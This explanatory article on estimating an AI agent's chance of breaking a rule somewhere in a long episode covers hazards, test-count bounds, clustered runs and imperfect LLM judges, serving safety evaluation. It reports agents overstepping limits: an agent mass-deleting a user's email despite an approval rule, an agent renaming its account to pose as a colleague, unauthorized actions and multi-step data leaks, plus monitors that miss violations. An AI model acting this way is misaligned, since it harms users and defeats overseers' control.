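# Estimating the chance that an AI agent violates a constraint somewhere in a long episode

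## The chance of a violation anywhere in an episode

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running code, calling outside services or sending messages. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes hundreds of times before it finishes. A rule such as "never delete a file outside this folder" has to hold at every action, because one breach can do all the harm the rule exists to prevent. Testers therefore want to know how likely an agent is to break a rule at least once between its first action and its last. This probability is hard to estimate because serious breaches are rare and testers can do only a limited number of runs. Much of the mathematics comes from medical statistics, which has long dealt with the time until a patient's first heart attack or death, and from the study of floods and other extreme events.

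### An inbox and one rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and tells it to delete nothing without approval. A *step* is one tool call or message by the agent, together with the environment's response. An *episode* is the complete run of steps, and its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of actions and observations. The approval rule is a *constraint*, meaning the agent must not break it at any step, whether or not the inbox ends up clean. A *violation* is a step, or a state reached through several steps, that breaks a constraint.

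Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* to illustrate how such rules fail. The user tells the agent the approval rule, and the agent obeys it. After a long stretch of harmless conversation, the user returns to the inbox without repeating the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval.

Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it began mass-deleting her email anyway, and that she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The same workflow had worked well on a test inbox for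 weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

An agent that files a newsletter in the wrong folder has made a task error. It can move the message back, and if the inbox is in order at the end, the error has only wasted time. An unapproved deletion counts as a violation from the moment it happens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its definitions. Task completion depends only on the final state, while policy-compliant completion also requires that every action along the way was authorized. A malformed tool call can therefore be a recovered error, but an unauthorized disclosure is a safety failure whatever the final answer. Shen and colleagues also count a trajectory as unsafe even if the agent later repairs the damage. A yes-or-no count of violations doesn't measure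 severity, so an evaluator who wants to excuse an agent that restores a message from the trash a minute later has to write that exception into the constraint.

Success at the task is weak evidence of compliance. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) scores the two separately and reports behavior that the user had not authorized in 1,209 of 6,327 completed runs.

Some violations result from several steps combined. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. A checker that looked at each action alone might pass all three, but together they leak data. Such a violation occurs at the step that completes it, in this case sending the email.

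### From steps to the episode

Number the steps of an episode from 1 to T. Let V(t) equal 1 if a violation occurs at step t and 0 if it does not. The time of the first violation is the smallest t for which V(t) = 1. The largest of the values V(1), …, V(T) is 1 if anything went wrong at any point and 0 if nothing did, so

episode violation probability = P( max of V(1), …, V(T) = 1 ).

This probability depends on the mix of tasks and on the randomness in the agent and its environment. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, estimates it directly as the fraction of simulated trajectories that contain a violation.

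The *per-step violation rate*, the share of all steps that are violations, is easier to calculate from a log of agent activity, but it is a poor guide to how many episodes contain a violation. If 100 episodes of 100 steps each include 50 unapproved deletions in total, the per-step rate is 0.5%. The share of episodes with a violation is 1% if all 50 deletions happened in one episode, but 50% if each happened in a different episode.

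The calculation requires the *hazard*, h(t), which is the chance that the first violation happens at step t, given that none has happened before. The denominator counts only the episodes that reach step t without a violation. An episode leaves this group permanently after its first violation, so the 49 further deletions in the disastrous run do not add to the hazard.

Hazards combine by multiplication. Say that 20 of 1,000 episodes have a violation at step 1, so that h(1) is 2%. Of the 980 still clean, 49 have their first violation at step 2, so that h(2) is 5%. The share still clean is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, and 931 clean episodes do remain. The multiplication has to come out right, because the 980 in (980/1,000) × (931/980) cancels. Carrying on to step T gives an exact identity:

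episode violation probability = 1 − [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(T)].

That cancellation does not require the steps to be independent. The first deletion request may make the agent more careful about the next one, or a misreading at step 3 may cause errors at every later step. The hazards already include such effects, because each hazard is conditional on there being no violation so far. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022), an introduction to these methods for medical researchers, makes the same point about fitting hazards to data. The likelihood has the same form as one for independent yes-or-no events, so ordinary classification software can maximize it, but the method does not assume that the events are independent. The analyst makes one row of data for each step that an episode reaches without an earlier violation.

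When episodes differ in length, the reason each one ended matters. An agent that finishes at step 60 can't violate the constraint at step 61, but an episode that the evaluator cut off at step 60 to save money might well have had a violation later. Counting that episode as a clean finish would bias the estimate downwards.

### When the hazard is constant

If every step has the same hazard p, the chance of a violation somewhere in a T-step episode is 1 − (1 − p)^T. With a hazard of 0.1%, the chance over 500 steps is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. To bring that down to 1%, the hazard would have to be about 0.002%, or one first violation per 50,000 steps reached without an earlier violation.

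The formula assumes a constant hazard and can be far off when the hazard changes during an episode. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the episode, or hold out for a larger one. Giving in is only a stand-in for breaking a safety rule, but the structure is the same. Across 84,540 trajectories from eight models, agents gave in at the first step 6.2% of the time. If that rate had applied at all 20 steps, about 72% would have given in by the end. Only 17.6% did, which implies an average hazard of roughly 0.7% per step after the first.

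Agents may become less likely to violate a constraint as an episode goes on, but the pooled figures cannot establish this. The experiment mixed eight models and 64 conditions. The combinations most prone to violations would drop out early, so the pooled hazard could fall even if no agent's own hazard changed. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a result of this kind for task-success curves, showing that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can look exactly like a declining hazard.

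When the hazard varies within known limits, the constant-hazard formula still gives bounds on the chance of a violation. Shen and colleagues let the hazard depend on the complete history before each opportunity to break the rule. If the hazard is at least ε after every history without a violation, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. By the same argument, if the hazard is at most δ after every such history, that chance is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n.

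They also show that a violation becomes certain in an endless run if the lower limits on the hazard add up to infinity. A hazard that stays above zero is not enough. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves at every step, the total chance of a violation stays below 2%, however long the agent runs. So a claim that every agent will eventually break its rules depends on how the hazard behaves very late in a run, where nobody has data. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, a violation eventually occurs with probability 1, but this follows from how they set up the model's states, and they base their predictions on a limited number of steps.

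### Two agents, two rankings

Because episodes differ in length, an agent with a higher hazard can have a lower episode violation probability. In the table, agent A has twice the hazard of agent B but finishes in an eighth of the steps, so it is less likely to commit a violation during an episode.

| | Hazard per step | Steps per episode | Violation in one episode | Violation over 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
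| Agent A | 0.2% | 50 | 9.5% | 55% |
| Agent B | 0.1% | 400 | 33% | 33% |

If both agents do the same job, A is safer, because a user who wants one clean inbox runs a 9.5% risk of a violation with A and a 33% risk with B. But if B's 400 steps accomplish eight times as much, A needs eight episodes to do the same work, and the chance of at least one violation among them is 55%. An evaluator has to decide whether to compare the agents per step or per finished job before saying which is safer.

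### Choosing the clock

A hazard is a chance per unit, and so far that unit has been a step. The unit could also be a thousand tokens, a minute of the time a human would need for the task, or a *safety-critical opportunity*, meaning a step at which a violation is possible.

These clocks can give very different lengths for the same episode. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then waited for a reply until the run ended. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 agent actions, but only two of them changed anything outside the agent, and those two did the damage. They also note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so part of a high step count may reflect failed attempts more than the size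 of the task.

Most steps offer little chance to do lasting harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls as apparently irreversible. The figure is rough because an AI model made the classifications and because sampling by tool call gives extra weight to deployments with long runs. At that rate, a 500-step episode contains about four irreversible actions. Reversible actions can also break rules, but if all of the 39% risk from the earlier example came from those four, the hazard would be about 12% at each of them and zero at every other step.

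If the same agent gets an inbox job with 20 deletions in 500 steps, the per-step forecast is still 39%, but the per-opportunity forecast, at 12% per deletion, is above 90%. This difference is the best argument for counting opportunities when the next job differs from the test, and Shen and colleagues state their bound in opportunities rather than turns of dialogue. But somebody has to decide beforehand which steps count as opportunities, and a list of dangerous actions can miss the harmless-looking steps that build up to a leak like the one in *SafetyDrift*.

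Research on whether agents finish their tasks usually measures task length by how long the work would take a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, which gives each agent a half-life. Human time makes tasks comparable across agents that work at different speeds, but it measures the difficulty of the task, not the length of the run. An hour of human work might contain one email deletion or fifty. Tokens have a similar weakness, since an agent that reasons at length before each action uses many tokens without acting.

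The choice of time scale can produce a spurious finding. *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications* (Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues, 2026) studied 29,607 older patients with fractures in German hospitals, some admitted before their hospital earned a quality certificate and some after. Certification seemed to raise the hazard of death by 13% when time was measured by calendar date, but the difference was only 4% and not statistically significant when time was measured in days since admission. The risk of death was highest just after admission, and on any given date the patients admitted before certification were further past that period. Comparing two agents at equal token counts can mislead in the same way if one writes tersely and has nearly finished its task while the other is still at the start.

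### What "worst case" refers to

People who discuss agent safety use "worst case" for several different maxima. The episode violation probability uses the maximum over the steps of one episode, so one deletion makes the whole episode count as a violation even if the other 499 steps are harmless. Some evaluators replace each step's 0 or 1 with a *risk score*, which rises as a violation comes closer, and the worst step is then the one with the highest score. But the probability still averages over tasks, so an agent can have a low value overall while failing almost every time on one kind of request.

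A red team tries to provoke failures, so it usually looks for the worst task or prompt. Violation rates can differ greatly between tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran one agent on four categories of work and recorded violations in 3% of code-debugging runs, 4% of system-administration runs, 80% of data-handling runs and 100% of research and communication runs. The pooled rate, 52%, is not close to the rate for any of the four categories. The 100% figure is somewhat doubtful, because the labels depended on which tools the agent used and could not reflect whether private data had been properly removed from an outgoing email. Wording and context also matter within a single task. In tests by Shen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of long-history runs when the user restated the rule, and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only in the earlier conversation.

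For a company that runs an agent all day, the worst case is the worst episode in the whole deployment. Even if each episode has only a one in 10,000 chance of a violation, which would look excellent in a test, at least one violation is almost certain over 100,000 independent episodes.

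## What a count of whole episodes can establish

Showing that an agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of violating the constraint in an episode takes about 30,000 test episodes without a violation. The calculation treats each episode as a single trial that either contains a violation or doesn't, so the tester doesn't need to know how many steps an episode had or where a violation happened.

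Counting whole episodes avoids any assumption about how steps depend on each other. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) applies the same reasoning to robots. It treats a complete simulated run as one random draw, so its bounds depend on the number of runs and the error rate the tester accepts, however complicated the robot is.

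The episodes themselves must be independent, and each must have the same chance of a violation. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the method to control policies, draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode. The inbox agent would need a freshly drawn inbox and request each time, and no memory of earlier runs. The test episodes must also resemble the ones the agent will meet in use. Vincent and colleagues assume that their simulator matches reality exactly, and concede that no simulator does.

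### The bound after a clean test

If the episode violation probability is p, then n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 2%, 300 clean episodes in a row would have a chance of about 0.2%, so a tester who sees them can rule out 2%. At p = 0.5% the chance is 22%, and the tester can't rule that out. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

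upper confidence bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 clean episodes, the bound is 0.99%. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, an approximation called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact sample sizes: 299 clean trials for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. A rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials, unless the tester uses sampling methods designed for rare events.

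When some episodes do contain a violation, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. For k violations in n episodes, the bound is the value of p at which

P(k or fewer violations in n episodes) = 0.05,

with the probability on the left taken from the binomial distribution. A single violation in 300 episodes raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the tester would need 473 episodes with no second violation. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates the bound at 90% confidence, where it's a little lower. For 300 trials it is 0.8% with no unsafe outcome, 3.1% with five and 5.1% with ten.

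The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers used it on many agents, at least 95% of them would get a bound above the true probability. This holds for every sample size and every true probability, provided each tester fixed the number of episodes in advance and did not use the results to decide when to stop.

The bound also fails if the tester chooses which version of an agent to report after seeing the results. Someone who tests ten versions and reports only the one with the best record has had ten chances to get a lucky result, and Vincent and colleagues show that the bound then needs a correction. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by ten, which raises the bound for 300 clean episodes from 1.0% to about 1.75%.

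A test with no violations is weak evidence that violations never happen. An agent that violates a constraint in one episode out of 1,000 will complete a 300-episode test without a violation 74% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is zero when no harmful sample appears.

### Counting steps instead of episodes

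Three hundred episodes of 100 steps contain 30,000 steps. Putting n = 30,000 into the formula gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of a violation per step. As a bound on the episode violation probability, that figure is a hundred times too low.

Suppose the tester notices this and converts the figure back to the chance of a violation in 100 steps, assuming that the steps are independent and have a constant hazard. That chance is at most 1 − (0.05^(1/30,000))^100 = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, the same bound as from counting 300 episodes. So even if the steps are independent, the tester learns nothing more about 100-step episodes by counting steps instead of episodes.

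If the steps within an episode are dependent, the per-step claim fails too. For example, an agent might misread the rule at the start of one episode in 1,000 and then break it at every step. Its per-step violation rate would be 0.1%, ten times the claimed bound, yet 74% of 300-episode tests would find no violations. The claimed bound would therefore be wrong in 74% of tests, when it should be wrong in at most 5%.

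Kaur describes the same mistake in red-teaming. An expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial. To run a second, the expert has to start again with nothing carried over from the first.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose a tester runs each of 100 tasks 30 times and sees no violation in 3,000 episodes. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, but this bound does not apply to new tasks, because 30 runs of one task are not 30 independent draws from the population of tasks. If one task in fifty involves a kind of request that leads the agent to delete without approval, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 tasks is of that kind. More runs of the same 100 tasks would not reduce that chance.

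Survey statisticians account for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the within-task correlation. The correlation is 0 if two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same outcome. With m = 30 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5. The 3,000 episodes then give about as much information as 194 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.5%, fifteen times the naive figure.

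Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a heuristic, and this example shows how rough it can be. One alternative is the beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own violation probability, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 0.75%. But if all the risk comes from a few tasks that go wrong in about half of their runs, the correlation is again about 0.5 and the bound is back at 1.5%. A tester who doesn't want to assume anything about the repeats can count tasks instead of runs. If 100 tasks have no violation in any run, the bound is about 3%, however strongly the repeats depend on each other.

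The tester can't estimate the correlation from the test itself, because it's a ratio of variances and 3,000 zeros don't vary within tasks or between them. The tester has to take a value from elsewhere, usually from data on whether agents complete their tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, 64 times each. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.66 for GPT-4o, depending on the difficulty level, and between 0.63 and 0.77 for GPT-5. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reported eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed all eight runs on 83 tasks, succeeded in all eight on 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

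These figures make 0.5 a reasonable guess for task success, but rare violations may cluster differently. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, measured the correlation between passages from the same document in whether their scores fell below a cutoff. It was 0.135 with the cutoff at the median and 0.027 with it at the 95th percentile. Noonan also constructs a case with the opposite pattern, in which the scores within a group are uncorrelated but high scores still occur together. Anyone who applies a correlation from success rates to violations should therefore try several values and report how much the bound changes.

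With a fixed number of runs, it's usually better to test more tasks than to repeat each one more often. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, in which differences between tasks account for most of the variation. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. In the violation test, 3,000 different tasks with one run each would justify the 0.1% bound if the tasks were independent draws. Often they aren't, because evaluators write many test items from one template or around one document. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such groups could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks, and tripling it has the same effect as cutting the sample to a ninth of its size.

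Readers can't always make the adjustment from published results. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A reader can put an interval on the share of prompts, 0.33% to 3.09%, but can't calculate the share of responses.

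### Eight successes in a row

Repeated runs of a task show how consistently an agent succeeds at it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. (Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs.) In τ-bench, the agent does customer-service jobs under a written policy, with a language model playing the customer.

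To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, which is slightly too high on average. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

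GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or 1.9%, so the tasks must have differed widely in difficulty. An agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance of success on each attempt at the rest would produce both figures. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, later ran ten open models through 23,392 episodes and also found systematic departures from the equal-difficulty formula.

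The same arithmetic applies to violations, with "clean" in place of "successful". Suppose an agent's probability of a violation averages 1% per episode. If the risk is the same for every job, a user who runs one job 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one violation. If instead 1% of jobs go wrong every time and the rest never do, one user in a hundred sees a violation in every run and the others see none. Running each job once can't distinguish these cases, but repeated runs can after some violations have occurred.

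pass^k on τ-bench is not itself a measure of compliance. The benchmark scores the state of the database at the end and the information that the agent gave the customer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without asking for confirmation, against the policy, and still get full marks.

### When the judge is wrong

So far, the count has assumed that someone can tell whether an episode contains a violation. With thousands of long trajectories to check, evaluators often leave this to another language model. Such a judge has a *sensitivity*, the share of episodes with a violation that it flags, and a *specificity*, the share of clean episodes that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the relation between the flagged rate and the true rate p in its simplest form:

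flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 episodes contain a violation, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The judge flags about 109 episodes, and more than nine in ten of the flags are false alarms. The raw count gives an estimated violation probability of 1.1%, but the true probability is 0.1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show at what true rate the bias changes direction. For this judge, the raw count overestimates the rate when the true rate is below about 9% and underestimates it above that.

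Solving the equation for p gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers in the table, the correction returns 0.1%, as it should. But the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from episodes that humans have labelled, and at low violation rates a tiny error in the specificity makes the estimate badly wrong. If the tester believes the specificity is 99% and it is really 98.8%, the corrected estimate is 0.32%, about three times the true rate. If it is really 99.2%, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of peer reviews. It set the estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate was below the false-alarm rate, which was 3.2% in that study, but a zero obtained this way is not evidence of safety.

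Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the test. When p is small, nearly all of the labelling uncertainty comes from the specificity. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 labelled clean episodes, more than the test itself uses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, because the judge is then hardly better than guessing.

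A remedy that takes less work is to have people read every flagged episode. In the example, they would read 109 trajectories instead of 10,000 and eliminate the false alarms. The missed violations would remain, and they can be the larger problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to technical failures and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect.

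The system most often missed defects that spanned several turns, such as mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order. Violations like the leak in *SafetyDrift*, where each action looks harmless alone, are of this type. Zhang and colleagues add that no correction can recover the true rate when the gate flags nothing.

The tester can still put an upper bound on p if they know a minimum for the judge's sensitivity. The flagged rate is at least sensitivity × p, whatever the specificity, so the tester can divide the usual bound by that minimum. In one batch, the coffee brand's gate caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%. If a judge flags 22% of episodes containing a violation, 300 unflagged episodes would give a bound of about 4.5% instead of 1%.

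### Using scores instead of counts

If a tester has a risk score for each step, the highest score in an episode summarizes that episode. Suppose the tester has recorded this maximum for 300 episodes and runs one more. If all 301 maxima are independent draws from the same distribution and no two tie, each episode is equally likely to have the largest, so the probability that the new episode's maximum exceeds all the earlier ones is 1/301, or 0.33%. After n episodes the probability is 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution.

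This 0.33% is an average over all the tests the tester might have run. In some tests the largest score is low by chance, and new episodes will exceed it more often. To be 95% confident, the tester has to allow for an exceedance probability of 1 − 0.05^(1/300), the same 0.99% as before. Vincent and colleagues generalize this method by using one of the ranked scores as an upper bound for any chosen quantile. They checked it on simulated robots by recalculating the bound 1,000 times from fresh batches of 100 runs, and it held at least as often as the stated confidence level. For the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, the method needs at least 299 episodes, the same number as a yes-or-no test with no violations. Noonan notes that both guarantees generally fail when episodes are clustered, as they are in repeated runs of one task.

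The margin between the highest score and the violation threshold does not by itself change the bound. If a violation begins at a score of 1.0, tests with highest scores of 0.3 and 0.99 both give a bound of 0.99% on the chance of a violation. Getting a tighter bound from the first test's wider margin requires an assumption about how quickly high scores become rarer.

### What a prior adds

A tester needs a *prior* to calculate the probability that this particular agent is safe, because a confidence bound doesn't give that probability. The prior is a distribution that describes what the tester believed about p before the test. A beta distribution with parameters a and b is convenient because the updated belief after n clean episodes is also a beta distribution, with parameters a and b + n.

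With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), 300 clean episodes give a 95% upper bound of 0.99%, almost the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another common default, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 0.64%. Neither default adds much information. If the tester also counts 2,700 clean episodes from the agent's previous version as full evidence about the new one, the uniform-prior bound falls to 0.1%, but nine tenths of the evidence then comes from an agent that is no longer in use. How much of that evidence to keep depends on the tester's judgment of how much the update changed the agent's behavior.

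A test with no violations can't be used to estimate the within-task correlation, but the tester can also use a prior for it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) fits a Bayesian beta-binomial model to questions clustered by task, and reports no ready-made non-Bayesian method for its setting. If a test has no violations, the bound from such a model would depend heavily on the prior for the correlation, so the tester should report the bound under several priors.

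Kaur expresses the update as odds. Suppose a tester thinks an agent's probability of a violation per episode is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 300 clean episodes, the probability of the worse case falls only from 50% to 46%, because the agent would usually pass in either case. If the two possibilities are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result lowers the probability of the worse case to 18%.

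Priors have the most influence when a tester thinks that violations may be impossible. Suppose the tester gives that a 50% chance and spreads the other 50% evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. After 300 clean episodes, the probability that violations are impossible is 99.7%. It is this high because the even spread puts almost all of its weight on agents that violate the constraint often, and those are easy to rule out. If the alternative is instead an agent with a violation probability of 1 in 1,000, the same 300 episodes raise the probability only from 50% to 57%. The tester may still have a good reason to expect zero that doesn't depend on the episodes, for instance that the agent's account has no permission to delete email.

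## How dependence between steps changes the episode risk

A tester sometimes knows how often individual steps break a rule but not which violations happened in the same episode, for example when a monitor samples single actions from live use. If every step has a 0.1% violation rate and an episode has 500 steps, the episode violation probability could be as low as 0.1%, if the episodes with a violation break the rule at every step, or as high as 50%, if no episode has more than one violation.

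### What step rates alone can establish

Let p(t) be the share of all episodes that have a violation at step t, counting an episode that has already finished as clean. Unlike the hazard, p(t) includes episodes that had an earlier violation. Whatever the dependence between steps,

largest p(t) ≤ episode violation probability ≤ p(1) + p(2) + … + p(T).

The left side holds because every episode with a violation at step t has at least one violation, so the share of episodes with a violation can't be smaller than any p(t). The right side holds because the average number of violations per episode is the sum of the p(t). That average can't be smaller than the episode violation probability, since the count is at least 1 in every episode with a violation and 0 in the rest.

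The right side is the union bound, and the two limits together are an example of Fréchet bounds. No tighter limits follow from the step rates alone. The lower limit is exact if every episode with a violation has one at the riskiest step, and the upper limit is exact if no episode has more than one violation.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example that reaches both limits. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. If both steps are clean only on heads, half of all episodes contain a violation. If step 1 is clean only on heads and step 2 only on tails, every episode contains one. Each step has a 50% violation rate in both cases, and treating the steps as independent would give an episode risk of 75%.

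For two steps with known violation rates, the correlation between them determines the chance of at least one violation. For three or more, the rates and the correlations between all pairs are not enough. For example, suppose steps 1 and 2 are independent, each with a 50% violation rate. If step 3 is a violation whenever exactly one of the other two is, 75% of episodes contain a violation. If step 3 is a violation whenever the other two have the same result, all episodes contain one. In both cases, step 3 has a 50% violation rate and every pair of steps is uncorrelated.

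### When the independence formula is an upper bound

Treating the steps as independent gives

1 − [1 − p(1)] × [1 − p(2)] × … × [1 − p(T)].

This formula has the same form as the exact identity for hazards, but its rates include episodes with an earlier violation. If violations tend to occur together, it overstates the episode risk.

A precise condition for this comes from work on machine reliability at Boeing. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) call random variables *associated* if any two functions of them that are nondecreasing in each variable have nonnegative covariance. The general theory appeared a year later in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

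To apply the condition, let C(t) be 1 if step t is clean and 0 if it is a violation. If the violations are associated, so are the C(t). Neither C(1) nor the product C(2) × … × C(T) can decrease when one of the C(t) increases, so their covariance is at least zero. That means

P(all steps clean) ≥ P(step 1 clean) × P(steps 2 to T clean).

Separating the steps one at a time gives P(all steps clean) ≥ [1 − p(1)] × … × [1 − p(T)], so the independence formula gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation during the episode.

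Many kinds of dependence meet the condition. Independent variables are associated, and so are nondecreasing functions of them. Suppose that the ambiguity of a request, the clutter in the agent's context and some random noise at each step are independent, and that increasing any of them can turn clean steps into violations but never the reverse. The violations are then associated, even though the same ambiguous request affects all 500 steps.

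Esary and colleagues also show how the condition can fail, using the example of a machine that breaks down and gets repaired. If the machine's state at each moment depends only on its state just before, association requires that a broken machine be at least as likely as a working one to be broken at the next moment. An agent could fail to meet this requirement if its user notices the first unapproved deletion and repeats the rule, because another deletion then becomes less likely than if the first had never happened.

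One violation can also make later ones less likely, since an agent can delete a file only once. *Negative Association of Random Variables*, by Joag-Dev and Proschan, studies this kind of dependence and applies it to sampling without replacement. Perhaps the most common example is a test that stops each episode at its first violation. No episode then has more than one violation, so the union bound is exact. If each of 500 steps has a 0.1% chance of being the one where the violation happens, the episode risk is 50%, while the independence formula gives 39%.

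This error is small when the risk is low. If the step rates add up to S, the independence formula gives at least S − S²/2. When S is 1%, the result is at most 0.005 percentage points below the union bound, which is S itself, so the tester can use S without deciding whether the violations are associated.

Association is also more than the upper bound requires. It's enough that, at every step, episodes that have been clean so far are no more likely than the average episode to have a violation. Lin and colleagues relate the hazard to the step rate through ρ, the correlation between being clean at step t and having been clean at every earlier step. In terms of violations, their formula is

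h(t) = p(t) − ρ × √(p(t) × [1 − p(t)]) × √([1 − c] / c),

where c is the share of episodes that were clean before step t. Weak correlations matter a great deal for rare events. If p(t) is 0.1%, c is 90% and ρ is only 0.05, the hazard is 0.047%, less than half the step rate.

Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation ρ for both models they tested on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Multiplying the step success rates understated the chance of an unbroken run of successes at every length beyond a few steps. They found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions when they tested chains of questions and answers. These experiments measured mistakes in ordinary tasks, so they support the independence formula as an upper bound on the chance of a violation only if violations cluster the way mistakes do.

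### One average rate, three risks

If the violation rate averages 0.1% per step, the expected number of violations in a 500-step episode is 0.5. If the steps are independent, about 39% of episodes (1 − 0.999^500) contain at least one violation.

Suppose that violations come in bursts of ten, as they might if an agent selects ten messages and deletes them one by one. To keep the average violation rate at 0.1% per step, bursts must start at one step in 10,000. About 5% of episodes then contain a violation. In extreme value theory, this clustering corresponds to an extremal index of about one tenth.

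Finally, suppose 99% of episodes have no risk, and in the remaining 1% the agent has misread the rule and violates it at 10% of steps. The average violation rate per step is again 0.1%. A risky episode is almost certain to contain a violation within 500 steps, so the episode violation probability is about 1%.

| Pattern of violations | Violations per affected episode | Episode risk over 500 steps | Episode risk over 5,000 steps |
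|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 1.3 | 39% | 99% |
| Bursts of ten | about 10 | 5% | 39% |
| 1% of episodes risky, at 10% per step | 50 | 1% | 1% |

An exact identity connects the first two columns of numbers:

episode violation probability = average violations per episode ÷ average violations per affected episode.

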